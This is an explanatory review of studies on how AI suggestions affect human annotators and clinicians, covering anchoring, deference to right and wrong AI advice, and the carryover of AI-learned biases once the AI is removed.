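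Using the same annotators in both rounds removes differences between groups, but by the second round the annotators also had more practice, and they were labeling a different dataset. The team can partly rule out the dataset as the cause, because the language model's own labels showed no similar shifts, and they probably would have if the comments had been very different. The effect of practice is harder to rule out, and measuring it would have required a group that worked without suggestions in both rounds.

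### Boundaries and meanings in video

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, controlled for practice effects by balancing across annotators whether they worked with or without AI first. The 18 annotators, all university volunteers, marked when events began and ended in surveillance-style videos, named each event and labelled it normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos with a model's proposals and five without, for a total of 180 sessions on 30 videos. No one saw the same video twice, and the choice of videos was also balanced across annotators.

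With proposals, the annotators took 23% less time and agreed with one another somewhat more. The agreement score, which compares how two people divide up a video and corrects for chance, was 0.67 with proposals and 0.62 without. The difference is small for a study of this size, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

Gutiérrez and colleagues examined what kind of disagreement had disappeared. When annotators saw proposals, those who marked the same event agreed more closely on when it started and ended, but the variety of event names hardly changed, and the number of segments per video varied more. The researchers conclude that the proposals mainly guided timing. That would be fairly harmless if annotators would otherwise have differed by a second or two for no good reason.

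The record of edits supports this only in part. Annotators accepted just 24% of the proposed segments unchanged and relabeled half of them. But they never deleted a segment, and they moved start and end times by less than a second and a half on average. Anchoring would also produce such small adjustments. Tidier timing probably doesn't explain all of the rise in agreement, because the score uses 25-second blocks and small changes in timing would rarely affect it.

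In their workshop abstract, Gutiérrez and colleagues report no "observed large aggregate shift away from human consensus". Annotators matched the consensus about equally well with the model's proposals (0.64) and without them (0.63). In the full paper, they warn against making much of this. The consensus for each video came from all six annotations, including the one being tested, so every annotation was partly compared with itself. Some of the six were also made with the proposals on screen, so any shift towards the model would have moved the consensus too. A better standard would use only annotations from people who never saw the proposals and exclude the person being tested.

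### Accepting wrong values and rejecting right ones

Beck and colleagues chose a task with known answers. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States tables from company reports, along with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves to control the mistakes. They counted accepting a wrong figure as undercorrection and rejecting a right one as overcorrection.

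About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong figures, while the sceptics rejected more correct ones. The sceptics were more accurate overall, and attitude predicted performance better than age or other demographic details did.

This does not mean that sceptics make better annotators in general. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything without looking would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted everything. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the harm from sceptics' unnecessary corrections could easily outweigh the benefit of the errors they catch. The study also measured attitudes without changing them, so something else about the sceptics, such as more careful reading, might explain the difference.

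Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and this extra effort led them to reject fewer. They accepted more wrong figures but also more correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made little difference, so people did not seem to form a lasting impression of the AI's quality from the start of the task.

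How often participants caught a mistake depended most on its kind. They caught 82% of figures with errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure. The experiment cannot show whether anchoring caused the missed errors, because every participant saw a suggestion. People who saw no suggestion might have chosen the same invalid figures because they misunderstood the rules.

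### Near-perfect consistency in a Latin treebank

Suggestions could also make an annotator look more consistent over time. In *Correction as Annotation*, Pizzorno (2026) built a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked, from household inventories written in Marseille between 1258 and 1446. He worked in nine rounds of about 200 sentences each. In each round, a program called a parser marked the grammar, and Pizzorno, an expert in Latin and this kind of analysis, corrected it. He then trained a new parser on all the sentences corrected so far and used it for the next round.

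Inventories often repeat the same phrases, so Pizzorno could check whether he had analysed them the same way in different rounds. He found 64 repeated word sequences, which gave 286 pairs of decisions about individual words. The part of speech matched in 99.3% of pairs and the grammatical relation in 99.65%. By contrast, the annotators who labelled social influence kept only about 65% of their labels.

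Part of this stability could come from the parser. In the later rounds, Pizzorno changed the parser's analysis of only 14–18% of the words. If a parser gives a phrase the same analysis twice and the expert accepts it both times, his decisions match even if he would have analysed the phrase inconsistently on his own. Pizzorno points out that he had no record of his earlier decisions when he met a phrase again. But each new parser had learned from his corrections, so its suggestions could repeat his earlier decisions.

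The text itself probably explains more. About a fifth of the sentences consist of the word *item*, a number and a noun, as in "item, two chairs". Anyone who knows Latin would label the number as a number every time, with or without a parser. The early parsers also made many mistakes, and Pizzorno changed 54% of the words at the start, so he was not simply accepting their suggestions. The only two sequences he analysed differently involved real choices, such as whether *lapidis* ("of stone") works as a noun or an adjective.

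Pizzorno describes the figures as an upper limit on his consistency across the whole collection, because repeated phrases are the easiest to analyse consistently. To separate the parser's influence from his own consistency, he could analyse a sample of repeated phrases, including some that are hard to interpret, without seeing the parser's output. If he were still 99% consistent, the parser would explain little of the agreement between his analyses.

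### Careless errors or anchoring

Agreement with a model can also rise because its suggestions help annotators catch their own mistakes. Annotators overlook labels, misread sentences and click the wrong box, and a suggestion may make them look again. The crowdworkers who worked alone in the New York experiment had 20 labels to consider for every quotation, and they must have missed some that they would have accepted if prompted. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared AI alone, people alone and people with AI assistance at summarising news events. They consider language models good assistants but poor independent annotators.

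The made-up case with 80% accuracy shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the annotators label each comment themselves without copying the model, look again whenever it disagrees with them, and always get the answer right on the second look. They are then wrong only on the 4% of comments where they and the model both made a mistake, so their accuracy rises from 80% to 96%. The model matches them on the 80% of comments it gets right and on those 4%, so its apparent accuracy is 84%, the same as when they copied it half the time.

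A rise in the model's score therefore doesn't show whether the labels got better. The simplest check is to compare them with correct answers produced without the model's help. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) found in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* that the source of those answers matters. In their study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI classifier and once without, four weeks apart and in either order. The classifier had learned from other labels in the same public collection as the X-rays.

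The students' accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then read the same 50 X-rays without seeing the existing labels and judged 23 of them to be borderline. On the 27 clear ones, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline X-rays, where the students may simply have picked up the collection's way of labelling doubtful cases.

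The result is suggestive at best. With only 27 X-rays, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The three readers often disagreed before their discussion, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard. Of the 27 clear X-rays, 21 showed arthritis, so a student who said "arthritis" every time would have scored 78%.

Wrong suggestions can also show whether annotators are anchored. If they are, they will make a particular mistake more often when the model suggests it than when they work alone. A wrong suggestion should do little harm to annotators who use suggestions only to catch slips, because they will look again and keep their own answer. Neither the greenhouse gas experiment nor the New York experiment could test this. The greenhouse gas experiment included wrong suggestions but had no group working alone, while the New York experiment had such a group but no correct answers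 to check its labels against.

When there are no right answers, researchers can show two groups different plausible suggestions for the same items. Annotators who use the suggestions only to catch their own slips should end up with much the same labels in both groups. If each group's labels move towards the suggestions it saw, correcting slips cannot fully explain the changes.

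## Deference: how clinicians respond to right and wrong AI advice

A radiologist may have a good reason to change her reading to match an AI system's. If the system finds more cancers than she does, following it makes as much sense as listening to a better colleague. This is deference. It involves deciding whose judgment to trust, so it should depend on where she thinks the advice comes from and how often that source is right, while anchoring need not depend on either.

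One way to tell them apart is to keep the advice the same and change what people believe about its source. If their answers change, they are deferring at least to some extent, but if they don't, the cause remains unclear. This was the case for the crowdworkers who adopted most of GPT-4's labels whether or not they knew the labels came from AI.

Researchers have studied the effects of AI advice more closely in clinicians than in any other experts. In clinical cases, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up often shows the right answer, which is an advantage over most annotation tasks.

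### How much weight to give advice

When people give a numerical estimate before and after seeing advice, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a cardiologist looks at a scan and estimates that an artery is 40% blocked. An AI system estimates 80%, and the cardiologist settles on 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean the cardiologist ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 would mean the cardiologist adopted its estimate.

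Whether 0.5 is sensible depends on how accurate each of them is. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the AI this weight:

best weight = (cardiologist's typical error)² / [(cardiologist's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the cardiologist and the AI are both typically off by 10 points, the best weight is 0.5, which is the weight the cardiologist used. If the AI is typically off by only 5 points, the best weight is 0.8, and the cardiologist should have gone up to 72%. If the AI is typically off by 20 points, the best weight is 0.2, and 60% was much too high. The cardiologist's behaviour is identical in all three cases, so the weight of advice alone cannot show whether someone relied on the AI too much.

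An average weight can also mislead, because if half of a group ignores the AI and the other half copies it, the average is 0.5 even though nobody gave the AI's advice a weight near 0.5. Many clinical studies can't calculate a weight, because they ask for a category or diagnosis or collect no initial estimate. They instead compare how often clinicians are right when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

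### The same accuracy from a different source

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, varied the stated source of a test result and kept its stated accuracy the same. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the result came from an AI tool that used the patient's medical records, and told the rest that it came from a urine dipstick, a test familiar to family doctors. Both groups read that the test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one.

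These figures determine how far an estimate should move. A positive result is twice as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as common in infected patients (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to a third. A physician who starts with a 40% estimate of infection should therefore raise it to about 57% after a positive result or lower it to about 18% after a negative one, whichever test produced the result.

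The dipstick moved physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI moved them by 7.6 points less. Much of the gap came from physicians who disregarded the AI. About 34% of the AI group barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. Physicians who used the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but too weakly to its negative results. This also affected treatment, as physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

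Anchoring cannot explain the difference, because both groups saw the same results. The physicians trusted the AI less, and many who ignored it wrote that they were sceptical of the tool or could not see how it worked. Giving its advice somewhat less weight may have been reasonable, because the advice was partly based on information the physicians already had. The AI drew on medical records, and the descriptions the physicians read included some of the same details, such as age and other illnesses.

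But the physicians did not make this kind of allowance later in the study, when Huang and colleagues showed them an AI result together with a dipstick result. Those who were told that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account moved their estimates about as far as those who believed that the two results were independent. In low-risk cases, the informed physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often after a positive AI result and a positive dipstick as after an equally accurate positive AI result alone, though the dipstick added no information. Physicians can thus count the same evidence twice, even though they can give AI advice too little weight in other situations.

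The source of advice does not always matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes a 2021 experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Anchoring would produce this result, but the physicians may also have trusted both sources about equally.

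### Wrong suggestions and missing ones on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a well-known early experiment on wrong AI advice, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

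| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy drops sharply at every level of experience, but the drop may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had right AI suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, and did not compare the same mammograms with and without AI. Part of the gap could therefore exist because right suggestions raised accuracy, or because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

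It is also unclear whether the inexperienced readers trusted the system too much overall. They were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and wrong about 80% of the time when it was wrong, as if they followed it equally often either way. If these rates apply to the main set of 40 mammograms, they classified about 62% correctly, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. Their main difficulty was telling good suggestions from bad ones. The very experienced readers were better at this but still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

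A real system can also fail by leaving a cancer unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers also fixed their gaze on details slightly less often, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47.

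The readers did better, however, on the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked. The share they correctly judged to be normal rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case. Six of the ten readers found it suspicious on their own, but only two did with the AI, even though the AI had put three marks on the image. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, so they may have reassured the readers more than they alarmed them.

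Both results could also be explained by the readers becoming generally more reluctant to call a case suspicious by the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The AI could have caused this reluctance, but so could ordinary drift, because the AI round always came second and no group read the cases twice without AI. The readers' results on the 26 cancers that the AI did mark would help test this explanation. If the readers caught as many of those as before, or more, general reluctance could not explain the results.

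Even if the AI caused the drop, relying on it might be sensible in a clinic. The researchers chose the proportion of cancers that the AI missed in the test set, which was 14 of 40. The more cancers a system marks in practice, the less likely an unmarked image is to contain one. A reader who takes this into account will miss more of the rare cancers that the system leaves unmarked, but may still be more accurate overall.

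The MASAI trial in Sweden is strong evidence that AI can help in ordinary screening. Sánchez reports that the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two people. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

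MASAI measured the results of a whole screening procedure, so it does not show how often the AI changed a reader's mind. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a particular spot, which a clinician can quickly inspect. A written diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. This is plausible, though Sánchez acknowledges that nobody has tested it directly.

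### Diagnoses from language models

Trials in which language models offered diagnoses have had less encouraging results than MASAI. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it must have left a lot of good advice unused. The researchers did not measure why, but possible reasons include poor prompts and attachment to a first impression.

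In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how 44 physicians in Pakistan responded to bad AI advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

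Three physicians graded the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases came with flawed recommendations, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than these averages. Consulting the model was optional. About 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

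The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad AI advice after a course like this. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the physicians who saw three good recommendations and three bad ones may have scored higher or lower than they would have on their own.

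One trial in ordinary practice found no sign of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's output directly. The evidence is weaker than that, because the notes would also look alike if physicians copied a chatbot that usually reached the same conclusions they would have reached without it. The comparison could also miss a few harmful cases of copying among many harmless ones.

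### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors can sometimes notice that an AI is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether they do. The participants were 223 people who said they were physicians, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the treatment and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

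The labels were meaningless, and patients in both groups had the same chance of recovery. In the first experiment, the treatment raised that chance from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

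| | Treatment works (105 physicians) | Treatment is useless (118 physicians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The labels shifted treatment decisions and ratings by similar amounts in the two experiments, but the consequences differed. When the treatment worked, the physicians rated it about correctly for the "low sensitivity" patients but withheld it from almost half of them. When it was useless, they gave it to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and believed it helped both groups.

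The physicians' own decisions made the evidence harder to interpret. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them received a treatment that worked. This difference would make the label appear right. A typical physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without treatment.

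This excuse is weaker for the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. A typical physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, the same rate as among treated patients. Many physicians probably remembered the patients who were treated and recovered, who were about twice as common in the "highly sensitive" group, and gave too little thought to those who recovered without treatment.

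Some of the overrating may come from the wording of the question. Physicians who took "effectiveness" to mean the recovery rate would have answered about 70, because 70% of treated patients recovered, and the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments. But treated patients in the other group recovered just as often, so this reading cannot explain why physicians rated the treatment about 20 points lower for them.

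It is less clear whether the physicians were deferring to the AI in particular, because no group saw the same labels from another source. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, who were not told that the labels came from an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, those who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely, which would be expected if trust were driving their decisions. The physicians may simply have expected to see what the labels described.

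Vinas and colleagues also consider a more charitable explanation. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and because the disease was invented, the physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the label against. This explanation makes it reasonable to follow the AI for the first few patients, but it is less convincing as a defence of the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing what happened to all 60 patients.

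### Explanations, order and experience

An AI can also give reasons for its advice, which in principle lets people check it. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Participants could see a diagnosis with a confidence score alone, similar images, a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, or a plain-language explanation written by a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

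The written explanations had the strongest effect on lay people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that their accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a wrong diagnosis came with a convincing explanation.

The lay people and physicians are harder to compare directly because they had different tasks. According to TechFeed, the lay people distinguished melanomas from moles, while the physicians distinguished four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease. Medical students did the same task as the physicians but deferred to wrong advice noticeably more. The students have learned much of the same material, so the difference suggests that clinical practice matters as well as medical knowledge.

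Explanations may work differently when a trained reader can check them against the image. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, Abbate, Penco and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. In cases with deliberately conflicting AI advice, the radiologists showed automation bias 36.1% of the time and anchoring 33.9% of the time. When the AI also showed which parts of the image influenced it, both rates fell to about 17%. With only six radiologists, the study can't establish how well this would work elsewhere.

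Physicians in the dermatology study deferred to the AI more when they saw its diagnosis before forming their own, particularly if it came with a written explanation. The AI was equally reliable whether they saw its answer early or late, so a judgment about its reliability cannot explain the difference. Anchoring could explain it, as could the simpler fact that physicians who have already made a diagnosis can compare the AI's answer with their own.

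Two small imaging studies also found that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. This gave the study the unaided readings that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable on their own but only 23.3% with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group gave only 30 such readings, so this does not prove that experts are immune to wrong AI advice.

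In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant breast cases. Residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did about as well whether the output was right or wrong. But the early-stage residents assigned the correct BI-RADS category to only 44% of malignant cases even when the AI was right, and people who cannot yet classify an image themselves have little basis for rejecting advice about it, whether it comes from an AI or a person.

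Experience therefore protects clinicians mainly when they can compare a suggestion with something they know or can see. For example, an experienced reader can recognise that a marked blood vessel is a normal variation. The protection is only partial, as the very experienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment showed. It also seems weaker when the AI marks nothing, because there is no spot to inspect. Experience did not help physicians judge an invented treatment or work out how much a negative AI result should reassure them. Those tasks require skill in weighing evidence and knowledge of where the system fails, which years of practice do not automatically provide.

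If independent knowledge protects experts from wrong AI advice, relying on AI could make them more vulnerable by weakening that knowledge. A Polish study raised this concern when it found that endoscopists working without AI detected fewer precancerous growths after AI had become routine than before.

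## Carryover: what remains in people's judgments after the AI is removed

If the Polish endoscopists found fewer growths because they had been using AI, their decline is carryover. In short experiments, lay people repeat a model's mistakes after it is removed. There is less evidence on experts, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results.

### Four possible routes

One possibility is that people learn the model's decision rule. An annotator who has watched a model label every sarcastic comment as offensive may start doing the same, and her labels will get better or worse depending on whether the model was right.

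Exposure could also shift a person's threshold. A radiologist who has spent months dismissing an AI's false marks may start to require stronger evidence before she calls anything suspicious, even though she sees the shadows on a scan as well as before.

Someone who is used to having an AI check her work may also make less effort, and the habit may last for a while after the AI is removed. She could still do the job well if she tried. Deskilling is more serious, because concentrating isn't enough to recover an ability lost through lack of practice.

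### Separating skill from threshold

A radiologist who finds fewer cancers than before could have changed in any of these ways. Signal detection theory helps separate a change of threshold from the other changes. In this theory, every scan gives the radiologist some evidence for cancer, and she reports a cancer when the evidence passes her threshold. Scans with cancer give more evidence on average, but some harmless shadows look worse than some tumours, so any threshold produces both misses and false alarms.

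The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures how well she can tell the two kinds of scan apart. Psychologists write it as d′ ("d prime") and call it sensitivity, although doctors use that word for the hit rate alone:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of cancers she reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy scans she reports as cancer. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84.

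Suppose she starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. After a year of using AI, she reads scans without it, and her hit rate is only 69%. Her false-alarm rate shows what kind of change this is:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before using AI | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Afterwards, with a stricter threshold | 69% | 12% | 1.67 |
| Afterwards, with the same false alarms | 69% | 20% | 1.34 |

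If her false-alarm rate is 12%, she distinguishes cancers from healthy scans about as well as before but requires more evidence before reporting a cancer. If it is 20%, she has become worse at distinguishing them. Her hit rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone which change occurred.

Even d′ doesn't separate lost skill from lack of effort, because a reader who hurries also confuses more scans. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give the reader a good reason to try her hardest and see whether her d′ recovered.

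### Repeating a biased AI's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, directly tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it is removed. Participants diagnosed a made-up disease called "Lindsay Syndrome". The first experiment used 169 psychology students, and the other two used 199 and 197 people from Prolific. The researchers did not specifically recruit clinicians for any of the three.

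Each picture showed a tissue sample as a square of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite rule. The description here uses the first rule. The share of dark cells was 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% or 20%, so every sample had a clear right answer. To start, participants had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly.

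In the first experiment, everyone then classified 60 samples. One group worked alone, while the other saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The labels were wrong for the ten samples with 40% dark cells, all labelled positive, and right for the other 50. The first ten samples were all labelled correctly, which gave participants time to start trusting the AI. On average, participants misclassified 2.2 of the ten mislabelled samples when they saw the AI's labels and 0.7 when they didn't.

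The other two experiments added a phase without AI for people who had just used it. In the third, a further group worked alone first and with the AI afterwards. These were the error rates on the samples with 40% dark cells:

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second experiment: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
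| Third experiment: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after it was removed. In the third experiment, they did so almost as often as when they could see its labels. Practising alone first did not visibly reduce how often people made the mistake once the AI was introduced. In that experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

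The phase without AI also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither the instructions nor the AI had given an answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI called 58% of these samples positive, while people who had always worked alone called 43% positive. In the third, those who had already used the AI called 74% positive, and those who had not called 53% positive.

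Vicente and Matute consider whether participants were slow to start looking carefully again or had learned a new criterion from the AI. The second explanation fits the results better. All of the AI's answers, right and wrong, are consistent with calling a sample positive if more than about 35% of its cells are dark. Someone who picked up that rule would misjudge the samples with 40% dark cells, call the evenly split ones positive and get the rest right. Careless participants should also have misjudged the samples with 60% dark cells, which are just as close to an even split, but people who had used the AI got only 1–2% of those wrong when working alone. In this task, learning the AI's rule is the same as shifting one's threshold.

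Individual participants probably differed widely from the averages. Error rates varied so much that many participants must have made the mistake rarely or never, while a minority made it most of the time.

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but they tested participants without AI immediately after the phase with it. The participants also had no experience with the disease, and the paper mentions no feedback on their answers in the main task. A pathologist knows better what diseased tissue looks like, and later tests may correct her mistakes. The effect is not inevitable even among lay people, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduce it in the same task.

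### How a small human bias can grow

Vicente and Matute built the bias into their AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed how a model can acquire a bias from people's labels, strengthen it and pass it on to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants, also recruited through Prolific.

Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but the participants called 53% of all the sets sad. An image-recognition model trained on these 5,000 answers called 65% of new sets sad.

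The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a picture doesn't help predict a person's answer, a model is most accurate if it always gives the more common answer. To test this explanation, Glickman and Sharot trained one model on mostly correct labels and another on random labels, with 53% of the labels "sad" in each case. The first model classified 53% of new sets as sad, while the second classified all of them as sad. An annotation team with a slight bias and many careless errors could therefore produce a much more biased model.

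New participants judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with the model. For each of the 300, they gave an initial answer, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. The initial answers matter most because participants gave them before seeing the model's answer for that set. Working alone, participants called 50% of sets sad. With the model, they initially called 51% of sets sad in the first block and 61% in the last.

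Other groups saw answers from people, or saw answers with a false description of where they came from:

| Actual source | Stated source | Sets called sad | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | AI | 61% in the last block | 33% |
| Model | another person | 55% in the last block | 17% |
| People | AI | 55% in the last block | 32% |
| People | another person | 51% on average, no significant change | 11% |

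The stated source had a large effect on how often people gave way in a disagreement, which is a sign of deference. Both the stated source and the actual source affected how much of the bias people learned. The human answers in this experiment leaned towards "sad" only 55% of the time, so they contained less bias to pick up than the model's answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people resist bias from other people.

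The same kind of learning can improve judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working alone, they were off by an average of 15.0 percentage points. When they saw an accurate algorithm's estimate after giving each of their own, the average error in their own estimates fell to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by only about 2 points. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm, and for longer, and their own estimates became 5 points too high.

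In the experiments with faces and dots, participants kept seeing the AI's answers between their own judgments, so these experiments don't show what happens once the AI is gone. In an experiment that comes closer to showing this, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards, they chose the White man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A group that saw abstract patterns instead of these pictures showed no such rise. The researchers leave open how long any of these effects last.

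### A nurse practitioner who anticipated the model

*When the Model Trains You* (Kwong and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible case of carryover in an expert. Kwong's team was developing a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant with a swollen kidney has a blockage that needs surgery. They ran it in a silent trial, in which researchers record a model's predictions while clinicians treat patients as usual. According to *The silent trial*, an account of the same project, the clinical team did not see the predictions during the first silent trial, in 2020.

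A nurse practitioner began to anticipate a model's predictions. Over three years, her referrals for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58% of patients. Kwong and colleagues call this "induced belief revision" and suggest that repeated contact with the research data gave her this intuition.

This explanation is plausible, but a case study can't confirm it. A clinician's practice can change a good deal in three years as she sees more patients and learns how they fare. We can't estimate from one clinician how her referrals would have changed without the project. A comparison with similar clinicians who had no connection to the model would have helped.

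The model would also be a more likely cause if the scan referrals she stopped making were mainly for children it rated as low risk. Whatever the cause, the change may have been good for the children if the scans she no longer ordered were unnecessary.

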